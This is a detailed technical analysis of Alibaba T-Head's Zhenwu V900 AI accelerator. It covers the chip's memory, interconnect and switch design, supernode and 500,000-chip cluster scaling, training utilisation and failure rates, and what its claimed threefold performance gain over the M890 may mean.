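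T-Head's earlier chips are better documented. The 810E uses HBM2e. For the M890, the market-research firm TrendForce lists the memory type as HBM, and Peddie, in *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*, specifies HBM3. TrendForce's article also shows that the V900's 216 GB was on T-Head's roadmap in May, four months before the launch.

HBM comes in stacks of a few standard sizes, and six 36 GB stacks make exactly 216 GB. Six 24 GB stacks would make the M890's 144 GB, and six 16 GB stacks the 810E's 96 GB, so T-Head may have kept the same layout for three generations and used larger stacks each time. This is an inference from the capacities alone. The M890 could equally use four 36 GB stacks, and T-Head hasn't confirmed that the V900 uses HBM at all.

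Even if the V900 does have six stacks, its memory bandwidth would depend on how fast they are. A stack's bandwidth is the number of its data connections multiplied by the speed of each, as 王 explains. HBM3E, a common type with 36 GB stacks, has 1,024 connections and reaches about 1.2 TB/s per stack in its faster versions. HBM4 has 2,048 connections and reaches about 2 TB/s per stack at its standard speed. Six stacks would provide about 7.4 TB/s with fast HBM3E or 12.3 TB/s with HBM4. Bandwidth would be lower if T-Head had to use slower parts, which is possible because Chinese chip designers have limited access to high-end foreign HBM. Google's TPU 8t, which also has 216 GB, reads it at 6.5 TB/s. In the 16-chip example, the short-context ceiling would be about 1,200 tokens per second with fast HBM3E and about 2,000 with HBM4.

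## How are the chips joined into supernodes and clusters?

Large models need many V900s at once, so the connections between chips matter a lot. Inside a supernode, T-Head connects the chips with its switches and its own link protocol, ICN. T-Head and Alibaba Cloud have promised supernodes of more than 1,000 chips and clusters of up to 500,000, but they have published very little about the switches and networks these would use.

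### Why the chips exchange data constantly

Suppose 64 chips share a layer that multiplies a list of 8,192 numbers by a table of parameters. Each chip takes 128 of the numbers and the matching part of the table. Every output of the layer is a sum over all 8,192 numbers, so each chip has only a partial sum for each output. Before the next step can start, the chips have to add up their partial sums and give every chip the totals, an operation called an all-reduce. Models split this way commonly need two all-reduces per layer, or 184 for every token in a model with 92 layers.

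The chips can do little while they wait for the totals, because the next calculation needs them. In its slides, UALink (2025), an industry group that develops an open standard for links between accelerators, describes these stalls as a particular problem for reasoning models. These models generate long chains of tokens, and each token can't be computed until the one before it is finished.

Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic because their experts sit on different chips. Each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back. Alibaba Cloud's *UPN512技术架构白皮书v1.0* (2025) gives this as a main reason for linking more chips directly. It lists 8 experts for Mixtral, the earliest open model on its list, and 384 for Kimi K2.

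Training also requires a less frequent exchange of data between chips. Developers usually train several copies of a model in parallel on different text and average the copies' gradients once per batch. This moves a lot of data, but only once every few seconds or minutes, and software can do part of it while the chips are still computing.

Data centres connect accelerators through two networks. The direct links inside a supernode form a scale-up fabric, which APNIC's *Scale-up fabrics* (2025) defines as a fast, low-delay connection between accelerators within one server or rack-scale system. A scale-out network joins the supernodes through network cards. In the Panjiu AL128, the rack that houses the M890, these cards give each accelerator 400 to 800 gigabits per second (50 to 100 GB/s), according to Alibaba Cloud. If the stated figures are accurate, the V900's direct links are 12 to 24 times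 as fast as those network cards.

### Reading another chip's memory by address

T-Head says its supernodes have "native memory semantics" and "unified memory addressing". Both terms describe how one chip gets data from another.

On a scale-out network, chips exchange messages. 李 (2026), in *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地*, describes how this works on the networks common in AI clusters, where network cards can read and write an accelerator's memory directly:

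1. The server's main processor writes a work order with the location, size and destination of the data.
2. The processor notifies the network card.
3. The card reads the work order and fetches the data from the accelerator's memory.
4. The card sends the data to the card at the other end, which writes it into the other accelerator's memory.

For a small message, the main processor's part takes far longer than moving the data. Newer software lets the accelerator write its own work orders without the main processor. But Alibaba Cloud argues that accelerators are badly suited to this control work and waste computing cores on it.

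Memory semantics make the work order unnecessary. Every processor has instructions that load a value from a memory address or store one there, and in a supernode the same instructions also work on the memory of other chips. This requires unified addressing, in which every byte in the supernode has its own address. T-Head hasn't published its scheme. A simple one would number the memory consecutively, so that chip 0 has the addresses up to 216 GB, chip 1 those from 216 to 432 GB, and so on. Loading a value from address 700 GB would then work like this:

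1. A program on chip 0 issues an ordinary load instruction.
2. Chip 0's address hardware finds that the address belongs to chip 3, whose range starts at 648 GB.
3. Chip 0 sends a short read request over its direct links, and a switch forwards it to chip 3.
4. Chip 3's memory hardware reads the value, 52 GB into its own memory, and sends it back. No program on chip 3 takes part.

A Chinese industry white paper from July 2026 includes unified addressing in its definition of a supernode, according to the technology site 智东西. Under that definition, a group of servers without unified addressing doesn't qualify, however fast the network between them is.

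The pooled memory still isn't as good as one large memory. A V900 can fetch data from other chips at no more than 1,200 GB/s, while accelerators with similar amounts of memory read their own memory at several terabytes per second. Software therefore has to keep the data each chip uses most in that chip's own memory. It also has to prevent a chip from reading a value before another chip has finished writing it.

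### How far 1,200 GB/s goes

Mujtaba's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA’s Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* reproduces T-Head's May roadmap, which already listed 1,200 GB/s for the V900.

An all-reduce shows what the figure means in practice. One common method arranges the chips in a ring. If 64 chips each hold 1 GB of partial sums, each chip divides its data into 64 pieces. At every step, each chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After 63 steps, every chip has the finished total for one piece. Another 63 steps pass the finished pieces around the ring. With N chips, D gigabytes of data and a link speed of B, the time is

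time = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × D ÷ B

Each of the 64 chips sends 1.97 GB in all, which takes about 1.6 milliseconds at 1,200 GB/s.

The result depends on whether T-Head's 1,200 GB/s covers one direction or both. A link carries data both ways at once, and some companies add the two directions together. Nvidia's 1.8 TB/s for the B200 is such a total, while China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* gives the speed of Huawei's links in one direction. 赵's launch report uses only the term 片间互联带宽 ("inter-chip bandwidth"), which could mean either. If the figure covers both directions, a V900 can send only 600 GB/s, and the all-reduce takes twice as long.

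| Connection | Speed in one direction | All-reduce of 1 GB over 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| V900 links, if the figure is for one direction | 1,200 GB/s | 1.6 ms |
| V900 links, if it is for both together | 600 GB/s | 3.3 ms |
| Network card at 800 Gb/s | 100 GB/s | 20 ms |
| Network card at 400 Gb/s | 50 GB/s | 39 ms |

These are minimum times, since they leave out the delay at the start of each transfer. The delay hardly matters for 1 GB, but for the small amounts of data in text generation it matters more than bandwidth. For each token, Qwen3.8-Max passes 8,192 numbers from layer to layer, or 16 KB in a 16-bit format. Moving them around the ring at 1,200 GB/s takes less than 0.1 microseconds. But if each of the 126 steps has a delay of 150 nanoseconds, the same as T-Head's first switch, the delays add up to 19 microseconds. Over 184 all-reduces, that is 3.5 milliseconds per token, more than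 twice the time that 16 V900s would need to read the model's active parameters at 4 TB/s each.

For small amounts of data, software can avoid most of this delay by skipping the ring and having each chip send its pieces directly to the chips that add them up. Those chips then send the totals directly back to every chip. This takes two steps, so the delays fall to about 0.3 microseconds per all-reduce. It only works well if every chip can reach every other chip quickly, which the switches are meant to allow.

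### How ICN Switch 1.0 joins 64 chips

Joining 64 chips without switches would take 2,016 connections, and each chip would divide its bandwidth among 63 others. An M890 has 800 GB/s, so it could send less than 13 GB/s to any one of them. With switches, it can use all its links to reach any one chip.

Alibaba Cloud says ICN Switch 1.0 has a total bandwidth of 25.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) and lets 64 accelerators communicate without congestion. TMTPost's *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (2026) also describes 64 chips at full bandwidth. 钟 writes that T-Head's direct links could join only 16 chips before this switch.

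One switch can't connect all 64 M890s at full bandwidth. Its 25.6 Tb/s equals 3,200 GB/s, the combined bandwidth of four M890s, while all 64 have 51,200 GB/s, or 16 times as much. Sixteen switches could join the 64 chips if each M890 had 16 links of 50 GB/s, one to every switch. Each switch would then have 64 ports of 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s), which add up to 25.6 Tb/s. TechPowerUp's *Broadcom Ships 25.6 Tbps Network Switch on 7 nm Chip* reports that Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, another 25.6 Tb/s switch chip, can divide its bandwidth in the same way.

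T-Head hasn't published this layout. It is an inference that assumes the bandwidth figures for the chip and the switch either both cover one direction or both cover two. If the chip's 800 GB/s covers both directions but the switch's 25.6 Tb/s covers only one, eight switches are enough.

Alibaba Cloud's description of the AL128 allows for either 8 or 16 switch chips per group of 64 accelerators, because each group has eight switch modules with one or two 64-port chips in each. The example wiring suggests 16 chips, because each accelerator has two ports connected to every module. That makes 16 ports per accelerator and 1,024 for the group, which is the number of ports on 16 chips. But Alibaba wrote the description before T-Head announced the ICN Switch, and the description doesn't name the switch chip.

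The same description explains why Alibaba Cloud rents out M890s in groups of 64 although the rack holds 128. The AL128 contains two separate groups, and joining all 128 accelerators through a single layer of switches would require 128-port switches. The split into two groups may also be why the published delays differ. Mujtaba gives less than 150 nanoseconds between two chips connected through the switch, while China Daily (2026) reports hundreds of nanoseconds for the 128-chip server.

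Alibaba also says that the AL128 delivers internal bandwidth on the scale of petabytes per second, but the direct links of its 128 M890s add up to only about 0.1 petabytes per second. The claim must either include something else, such as the chips' own memory bandwidth, or be very imprecise.

### From 64 chips to more than 1,000

At 1,200 GB/s each, 64 V900s would need 24 of the old ICN Switch 1.0 units instead of 16. A single layer of these switches probably couldn't join more than 1,000 chips, because each switch would need a port for every chip and ICN Switch 1.0 appears to have 64.

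T-Head could use switches with many more ports or add a second layer of switches. In a two-layer network, the lower switches connect half of their ports to chips and half to the upper switches. Data between chips on different lower switches then passes through three switches instead of one. The table compares the options for 1,024 V900s at full bandwidth, again assuming that the chip and switch bandwidth figures are either both one-way or both two-way totals.

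| Design | Ports per switch | Links per V900 | Switches | Switches on the longest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 25.6 Tb/s switches | 1,024 | 384 | 384 | 1 |
| Two layers, 25.6 Tb/s switches | 64 | 24 | 1,152 | 3 |
| One layer, 102.4 Tb/s switches | 1,024 | 96 | 96 | 1 |

The design in the first row is unrealistic because Alibaba's AL128 allows at most 128 high-speed connections per accelerator, far fewer than 384. Two layers of the existing switch would work but would require more switches than accelerators.

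The extra layer of switches also adds delay. In a network from the Chinese supercomputer maker Sugon, a message takes 260 nanoseconds to pass through one switch and just under a microsecond to pass through three, according to 李. Alibaba Cloud argued against two layers for this reason when it described the AL128.

A faster switch would make a single layer more practical, but the switch would still need about 1,000 ports. Marvell's Teralynx T100, a new 102.4 Tb/s chip, supports up to 512 ports, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. Broadcom (2026) also describes single-layer groups of 512 or more accelerators.

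Alibaba's UPN512 network design joins up to 512 accelerators in one layer and is meant to reach more than 1,000 later, according to BestHub's *How xPU Scale‑Up Networks Are Redefining AI Training Efficiency*. But UPN512 uses Ethernet switches, while ICN is T-Head's own protocol, and no published description connects UPN512 with the V900.

Whichever switch T-Head uses, 1,000 chips won't fit in one rack. Alibaba Cloud says that 128 accelerators come close to the limits of a rack's power supply, cooling and space. At that density, a supernode of 1,000 V900s fills eight racks. Copper connections lose too much signal to span that many racks. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) puts the practical limit for Nvidia's electrical links at about a metre. Alibaba expected to need optical links once a group reached about 256 accelerators. Optical links carry data further over thinner cables,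 but they cost more, use more power and fail more often.

The size also departs from Alibaba's earlier position. In its article on the AL128, Alibaba Cloud called groups of about 128 the most cost-effective choice and expected 64 to 128 accelerators to be enough for most inference for three years. In July, *2026年下半年，算力竞赛为何突然转向超节点？* (赵, 2026) still counted Alibaba among the companies that did not think bigger supernodes were better. T-Head hasn't explained the change, but training is one likely reason, since 1,000 V900s have enough memory to train a 10-trillion-parameter model in one supernode.

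The launch reports mention the "ICN Switch" without giving its version, port count or bandwidth. Full bandwidth among 1,000 chips is plausible with current switch technology, but ICN Switch 1.0 could provide it only with a very large second layer of switches.

### The new supernode server

Besides V900s and ICN Switch chips, the new server contains Panmai network cards, which link it to the rest of the cluster, and Zhenyue controllers, which run its solid-state drives. The drives can hold training data, saved copies of a model and key-value caches that don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The launch reports don't name the server's main processor.

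T-Head has one Panmai card in mass production, the 400 Gb/s Panmai 920, according to GMT8 Press's *Ali Pingtou Brother released the first smart network card Panmai 920* (2026). The new server may use this card or a successor.

Alibaba has also not published how many V900s fit in one server or rack. If the server keeps the AL128's layout, each module holds four accelerators. These modules slide in from the front and the switch modules from the back, at right angles to each other, so every accelerator module plugs into every switch module without cables. Alibaba says technicians can replace a faulty module in minutes, compared with hours in older designs. The rack can supply up to 350 kilowatts, and its liquid cooling can remove up to 2 kilowatts of heat per accelerator.

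### The 500,000-chip cluster

According to 理財周刊, a cluster of 500,000 V900s would consist of supernodes of about 1,000 chips each, joined by a data-centre network. That works out to about 500 supernodes. Memory addressing and the 1,200 GB/s links would work only within each supernode, and all traffic between supernodes would go through network cards.

赵's launch report says that a single cluster "can be extended to" 500,000 chips through Alibaba Cloud's newly designed network, which it doesn't name. The network that Alibaba Cloud uses for the M890 is HPN 8.0 (HPN stands for High-Performance Network). Its published limits have grown quickly:

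| Network | Published size of one cluster | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| HPN, 2024 | 15,000 GPUs | Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud ditches Nvidia's interconnect in favor of Ethernet* |
| HPN 8.0, as presented in 2025 | Up to 100,000 chips | BestHub's *How Alibaba Cloud’s AI Infra Predictable Network Is Redefining Large-Model Training* |
| HPN 8.0, August 2026 | Up to 130,000 chips of mixed types, extensible to a million | 钟 |
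| Unnamed network for the V900 | Up to 500,000 chips | Jessie Wu |

The 130,000-chip figure may come from the size of the switches, since two layers of 512-port switches can join 512 × 256 = 131,072 chips at full speed. Alibaba hasn't confirmed this. If this explanation is right, 500,000 chips would need a third layer or slower connections between parts of the cluster. Alibaba Cloud had already advertised a cluster of a million chips, so 500,000 looks attainable on paper but is no obvious advance.

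All of this describes a design limit. Alibaba can't have built the cluster, because the V900 isn't yet in mass production. A full cluster would use almost as many chips as T-Head had shipped by May, which was about 560,000. It would fill about 3,900 racks like the AL128, which could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts at their full rating. The largest comparable Chinese system is much smaller. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes Sugon's machine for just over 100,000 accelerators as the country's first of that size.

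Few jobs would need the whole 500,000-chip cluster. According to an industry rule of thumb in 赵's July article on supernodes, training a model with one trillion parameters takes about 5,000 accelerators, three trillion takes 10,000 and six trillion takes 20,000. The right number depends on the chip and how long the developer is willing to wait, but even 20,000 is only 4% of the cluster. Alibaba could still use the cluster to run many jobs at once and move chips between training and inference as demand changes.

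### How much of a large cluster does useful work

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPS utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic rate that goes into the computation the model requires. Waiting for data and recomputing results to save memory both lower it.

李 reports utilisation of 38% to 43% in data centres and says communication takes up 30% to 50% of the time in large training runs. The utilisation range matches the one Meta published for Llama 3.1 in 2024, so it may describe that run rather than data centres in general.

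Utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow. Huawei puts it at about 20% in a cluster of 100,000 chips with conventional connections and 35% with its own, according to 智东西's *通信墙不破，AI Agent算力不立！华为超节点“黑科技”详解* (2026). Huawei sells the better-performing product, and a second 智东西 article says similar Huawei figures came from a simulation. That article puts utilisation at "often under 30%", so the 20% baseline is also uncertain.

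Training becomes less efficient as supernodes are added, because computing a batch of the same size takes less time but exchanging gradients does not. Suppose each supernode of 1,000 V900s trains its own copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model, with gradients in a 16-bit format. After each batch, every chip has to average 20 GB of gradients with the matching chips in the other supernodes. Through 400 Gb/s network cards, this takes about 0.7 seconds with ten supernodes and 0.8 seconds with 500. If ten supernodes need 100 seconds to compute a batch, the exchange adds less than 1%. With 500 supernodes, the same batch takes 2 seconds to compute, so the exchange takes up 29% of the total time. This would reduce a utilisation of 40% to about 29%.

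Developers can overlap part of the exchange with computation or use larger batches, although very large batches improve the model less per token. Faster network cards also help, as do larger supernodes, because they keep the frequent exchanges within each layer off the slower network.

At 20% utilisation, 500,000 chips do as much useful work as 100,000 fully utilised chips, and at 35% as much as 175,000. 理財周刊 gives a hypothetical example in which 300,000 chips at 60% utilisation outperform 500,000 at 30%. Alibaba has published no utilisation figure for the V900.

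Failures also become more frequent with size. While Meta was training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, as 陶 notes. That is once every three hours. If every chip in a larger job caused interruptions at the same rate, the average time between them would shrink in proportion:

| Chips working on one job | Average time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 days |
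| 16,000 | 3.1 hours |
| 130,000 | 23 minutes |
| 500,000 | 6 minutes |

The V900's own failure rate could be higher or lower, and optical links would add more failures. Meta's run made progress more than 90% of the time because software restarted most of it automatically from saved copies. That approach becomes impractical at the largest scale. If a restart takes five minutes, a job on 16,000 chips loses less than 3% of its time to restarts, but a job on 500,000 chips spends almost as much time restarting as computing. Each restart also loses the work done since the last saved copy. To train one model on the whole cluster, Alibaba would need software that drops a faulty supernode and continues training on the rest.

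## How does it differ from the M890, and what does three times the performance mean?

T-Head describes the V900's speed only by comparison with the M890, which Alibaba Cloud has rented out since August. The published specifications give the V900 50% more memory and 50% faster links than the M890, while its claimed performance is three times as high.

| | M890 | V900 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 144 GB | 216 GB | 1.5× |
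| Inter-chip bandwidth | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s | 1.5× |
| Claimed performance | 3× the 810E | 3× the M890 | 3× |
| Chips linked at full bandwidth | 64 | More than 1,000 | About 16× |
| Number formats | FP32 to FP4 | FP32 to FP4 | Same range |
| Peak FLOPS | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

If the claims about performance and group size both hold, a supernode of 1,000 V900s has about 47 times the performance of 64 M890s, but only a factor of three comes from the chips themselves.

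T-Head calls its accelerators parallel processing units, or PPUs. In the May roadmap that Mujtaba reproduces, T-Head describes the M890's architecture as "fully upgraded" and the V900's as a "deep iteration". This suggests that the V900 refines the M890's design rather than replacing it. T-Head uses the word "breakthrough" only for the J900, which it plans for 2028.

### Both chips compute in FP8 and FP4

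The M890 already supports FP8 and FP4, although 理財周刊 lists them among the V900's upgrades. Alibaba said in May that the M890 natively supports formats from FP32 down to FP4, and 钟 lists MXFP4 for the cloud version. It is easy to mistake FP8 and FP4 for new additions because launch reports such as Zhang's present them as features of the V900 without mentioning the M890.

For the V900, T-Head reworked the Tensor Core, which does this arithmetic, and added scale formats and block sizes, ChinaTechNews reported. MXFP8 may also be new, since 钟 doesn't list it for the M890, but that list could be incomplete.

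The formats matter for the threefold claim because a company can get a large ratio by measuring its new chip in a shorter format than its old one. Huawei, for example, publishes a separate speed for each format. Its Atlas 650E server, with eight Ascend 950DT chips, reaches 3.40 PFLOPS in FP16, 6.43 in FP8 and 12.48 in MXFP4. (One PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS, or a thousand trillion operations per second.) The same hardware is 3.7 times as fast in MXFP4 as in FP16.

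The M890's threefold gain over the 810E may partly reflect this effect. Alibaba Cloud's *GPU instance families supported by ACS* describes an unnamed accelerator with the same memory (96 GB) and link speed (700 GB/s) as the 810E. The page lists FP16 for that chip but FP8 for several others. If the 810E has no native FP8, comparing the M890 in FP8 with the 810E in FP16 would roughly double the ratio. The V900 and M890 support the same range of formats, so T-Head could have compared them in the same format, but it hasn't said whether it did.

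### What T-Head may have compared

The launch reports word the claim slightly differently. 赵 writes that the V900's single-chip performance is three times the M890's, a comparison that excludes gains from linking chips together. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026) refers to "computing performance", and Zhang writes "roughly" three times. None of them specifies a number format, task or test.

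Three times the performance most likely means three times the peak speed. Engineers can calculate peak speed before a chip exists by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the operations each does per clock cycle and by the clock speed. T-Head's roadmap listed the threefold gain in May, alongside the same memory and bandwidth figures that Alibaba announced in September. Chen, in *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*, also reported at the time that T-Head expected the V900 to triple performance again. Because the figure didn't change between the roadmap and the launch, and T-Head was still testing samples in late September, it looks more like a design target than a test result.

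Even peak speed can be ambiguous, because some chips have two peak figures for the same format. These chips can skip zeros and finish in half the time if two out of every four parameters are zero. The *sparse* figure includes this speedup, while the *dense* figure is the speed without it. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), a proposal for metering AI chips' usable output, lists AMD's FP16 figures for its MI300X as 1,307 TFLOPS dense and 2,615 sparse. Most models don't have zeros in the required pattern, so the dense figure is usually the useful one. T-Head hasn't specified which kind it used, though there is no sign that it compared a sparse figure with a dense one.

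The claim could also refer to measured speed on a real task. Alibaba first announced that the M890 had three times the 810E's performance, without stating any conditions. By August the claim was narrower, and according to 钟 the official figure applied to training models for uses such as intelligent driving and embodied AI (AI that controls robots). These models are usually far smaller than the largest language models, so a copy often fits on one chip or a few and depends less on the links, which had improved by only 14% from the 810E to the M890. The V900's figure may have similar conditions that T-Head hasn't mentioned.

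For a real task to run three times as fast, the arithmetic would have to speed up by more than a factor of three. Suppose an M890 spends 80% of its time on arithmetic and 20% moving data, and the V900 moves data 1.5 times as fast. Moving data then takes 13.3% of the original time. To finish the task in a third of the original time, the V900 has to do the arithmetic in the remaining 20%, four times as fast as the M890.

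| What T-Head may have compared | Gain in dense arithmetic in the same format |
|---|---|
| Peak speed, same format, both dense | 3× |
| V900 in FP4, M890 in FP8 | About 1.5× |
| V900 sparse, M890 dense | 1.5× |
| A real task, with the 80/20 split above | 4× |

The second row assumes that FP4 is about twice as fast as FP8, as it is on Huawei's chips.

It is also unclear which M890 T-Head used for its comparison. 钟 gives the full name of the chip in Alibaba Cloud's servers as the M890P. T-Head hasn't explained the P, which may only indicate a different package, but a suffix can also mark a large difference in performance. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* cites 24.5 TFLOPS in FP16 for the K100, from the Chinese company Hygon, and 192 TFLOPS for the K100-AI.

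Software affects any measured comparison of the two chips. One update for the 810E made FlashAttention, a memory-saving method of computing attention, up to 85% faster, according to Alibaba Cloud's *SDK release note*. A later update raised average throughput for two DeepSeek models by 28% on one server. On the M890, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max model spent 35 hours rewriting a kernel, a small program that carries out one step of a calculation on the chip. The result was ten times as fast as the manufacturer's version, according to Alibaba. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* describes the manufacturer's version as a "reference implementation", which may not have been well optimised. If T-Head ran new software on the V900 and old software on the M890, part of the measured gain would come from the software.

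A threefold gain in performance per chip is also not necessarily a gain in efficiency. When Chinese state television showed a T-Head PPU with the 810E's memory and link speed in September 2025, it listed the chip's power as 400 watts. T-Head has published no power figure for the V900, and Alibaba gave none when it announced the M890. If the V900 is three times as fast as the M890 but uses three times as much power, a data centre with a fixed power supply could do no more total computation with V900s, although it would need fewer chips and fewer links between them.

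### Where the 0.6 PFLOPS figure comes from

An estimate of the V900's FLOPS has to start from the M890's, and Alibaba's announcement in May didn't give that figure. The number in circulation is 0.6 PFLOPS in FP16, which Mujtaba gave without a source in an article about the M890's launch. Peddie gives the same number. So does Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3*, which credits a comparison with Nvidia's A100 to an unnamed "report". That article shares several other details with Mujtaba's, so Mujtaba's was probably one of its sources.

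Chen and TrendForce covered the same launch but give no FLOPS figure. The three articles that do give one therefore only weakly confirm one another, and the number may come from a single slide, leak or estimate.

If the M890's reported 0.6 PFLOPS is correct and refers to dense computation, and if "three times" refers to peak FP16 speed, the V900 reaches about 1.8 PFLOPS in FP16. If speed doubled each time the number of bits halved, the V900 would reach about 3.6 PFLOPS in FP8 and 7.2 PFLOPS in FP4.

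Mujtaba calls the M890's 0.6 PFLOPS "comparable" to the A100, which makes it uncertain whether that figure is dense. The community page *HuaWei Ascend 910B* lists 312 and 624 TFLOPS for the A100 in FP16 and assigns them to two versions of the card, but they are the dense and sparse figures for both versions. The M890's 0.6 PFLOPS almost exactly matches the sparse figure. Either it is also sparse, which means about 0.3 PFLOPS dense, or Mujtaba compared a dense figure with a sparse one. If the M890's figure is sparse, the V900 would reach only about 0.9 PFLOPS dense.

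### Can it match the A100 and triple the H20?

Mujtaba also writes that the M890 is three times as fast as Nvidia's H20. A chip can be far ahead of the H20 in arithmetic and only level with the A100, even though the H20 is newer, because Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic performance heavily to comply with US export rules. The H20 is usually quoted at 148 TFLOPS in dense FP16, less than half the A100's figure, though its memory bandwidth is about twice the A100's.

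The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils the Zhenwu M890 as China’s NVIDIA alternative push hardens* makes a third comparison, between the M890 and Nvidia's H100 generation. The H100 reaches about 989 TFLOPS in dense FP16. The table compares three possible speeds for the M890 with all three Nvidia chips.

| Assumption | M890, dense FP16 | Compared with A100 | Compared with H20 | Compared with H100 | V900 if three times as fast |
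|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 PFLOPS is dense | 600 TFLOPS | 1.9× | 4.1× | 0.6× | 1,800 TFLOPS |
| 0.6 PFLOPS is sparse | 300 TFLOPS | 1.0× | 2.0× | 0.3× | 900 TFLOPS |
| Exactly three times the H20 | 444 TFLOPS | 1.4× | 3.0× | 0.4× | 1,332 TFLOPS |

The M890's FP16 speed cannot be both equal to the A100's and three times the H20's. The two claims are close enough that both could loosely describe the same chip, but they cannot be used to calculate its exact speed.

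These comparisons may not describe FP16 speed at all. In January, unnamed insiders said the 810E matched the H20, and T-Head later claimed that the M890 had three times the 810E's performance. TrendForce reports both statements, which together give "three times the H20". The A100 comparison may be just as indirect. TechNode's *Alibaba’s T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) reported that some upgraded versions of the 810E could surpass the A100, again according to insiders. 环球网's *阿里自研AI芯片“真武”亮相 “通云哥”黄金三角浮出水面* attributes that claim to foreign media.

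According to 环球网, the insiders said the 810E's overall performance exceeded that of Nvidia's A800 and matched the H20's. They can't have been ranking the chips by FP16 speed, because the A800 is an A100 with slower links and so is more than twice as fast as the H20 on that measure. A ranking by memory makes more sense. An AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's *Alibaba’s New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) puts the 810E between the A800 and the H20, and compares memory, link speed and the connection to the server, but not FLOPS.

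The 2025 television broadcast also showed a chart in which the PPU roughly matched the H20. *Alibaba’s AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20 in state-backed benchmark demo* reports that the broadcast gave no raw figures or test method.

The V900's dense FP16 speed is therefore probably between 0.9 and 1.8 PFLOPS, if the 0.6 PFLOPS figure is correct and T-Head tripled FP16 speed rather than some other measure.

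### Arithmetic is growing faster than memory and links

If arithmetic speed triples while the links become 1.5 times as fast, the chip has to perform twice as many operations on each byte that arrives over the links, or its arithmetic units will sit idle. This is the second such change in the Zhenwu line. The table sets the 810E's performance to 1 and assumes that T-Head meant the same thing by "three times" both times.

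| | 810E | M890 | V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed performance | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Memory capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 700 GB/s | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Performance per GB of memory | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Performance per GB/s of link speed | 1 | 2.6 | 5.3 |

For an operator replacing M890s, 1,000 V900s would provide the arithmetic of 3,000 M890s but the memory of only 1,500.

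Memory bandwidth matters even more than capacity here, but T-Head hasn't published it. The V900 could plausibly have 1.5 times the M890's bandwidth. The M890's HBM3 provides about 0.8 TB/s per stack at its standard speed, so switching to the same number of fast HBM3E stacks would be enough. With HBM4, the bandwidth would be about 2.5 times the M890's.

Other chip designers also struggle to increase memory bandwidth as fast as computing speed. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, peak BF16 speed grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth therefore rose about 1.75-fold over two generations. If the V900 has three times the M890's peak computing speed and 1.5 times its memory bandwidth, T-Head will have doubled that ratio in one generation.

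### Which tasks would run three times as fast?

The roofline model estimates a task's maximum speed from the chip's peak speed, its memory bandwidth and the number of operations the task does for each byte it reads:

speed = the lower of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph, this gives a line that slopes upwards and then becomes flat. Memory bandwidth limits the chip on the slope, and arithmetic speed limits it on the flat part. The two parts meet where the operations per byte equal the peak speed divided by the bandwidth, a ratio known as the machine balance. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) calculates a balance of about 213 operations per byte for Huawei's older Ascend 910A (256 TFLOPS divided by 1.2 TB/s), around 1.4 times the A100's.

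Suppose the M890 has a peak of 600 TFLOPS and reads its memory at 4 TB/s, and the V900 has 1,800 TFLOPS and 6 TB/s. None of these numbers comes from T-Head. The balance of compute to memory bandwidth is then 150 operations per byte for the M890 and 300 for the V900.

Each token requires two operations per parameter, and each FP16 parameter takes up two bytes, so the number of operations per byte equals the number of tokens the chip processes together.

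| Tokens processed together | M890 | V900 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 TFLOPS | 6 TFLOPS | 1.5× |
| 100 | 400 TFLOPS | 600 TFLOPS | 1.5× |
| 200 | 600 TFLOPS | 1,200 TFLOPS | 2× |
| 300 | 600 TFLOPS | 1,800 TFLOPS | 3× |
| 10,000 | 600 TFLOPS | 1,800 TFLOPS | 3× |

Shorter number formats don't change these gains if peak speed doubles each time the number of bits per value halves. In FP8, each byte supports twice as many operations as in a 16-bit format, but the chip also needs twice as many operations per byte to run at full speed.

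The V900's actual memory bandwidth would change the result considerably:

| V900 memory bandwidth | Gain with one token | Tokens needed for the full threefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 TB/s | None | 450 |
| 6 TB/s | 1.5× | 300 |
| 10 TB/s | 2.5× | 180 |

Training on large batches benefits most, because the chips process many thousands of tokens together. The optimizer's update of the parameters does very little arithmetic per byte, so it speeds up only as much as memory bandwidth does. But it happens once per batch and usually takes a small part of the training time.

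Reading a long prompt can also be three times as fast, because all the words are available from the start and the model can process them together. For Qwen3.8-Max, a prompt of 262,144 tokens takes about 10¹⁷ operations. Roughly half of these multiply tokens by parameters, and the rest compare tokens with one another. At the assumed peak speeds, 64 M890s would take about 2.6 seconds and 64 V900s about 0.9 seconds.

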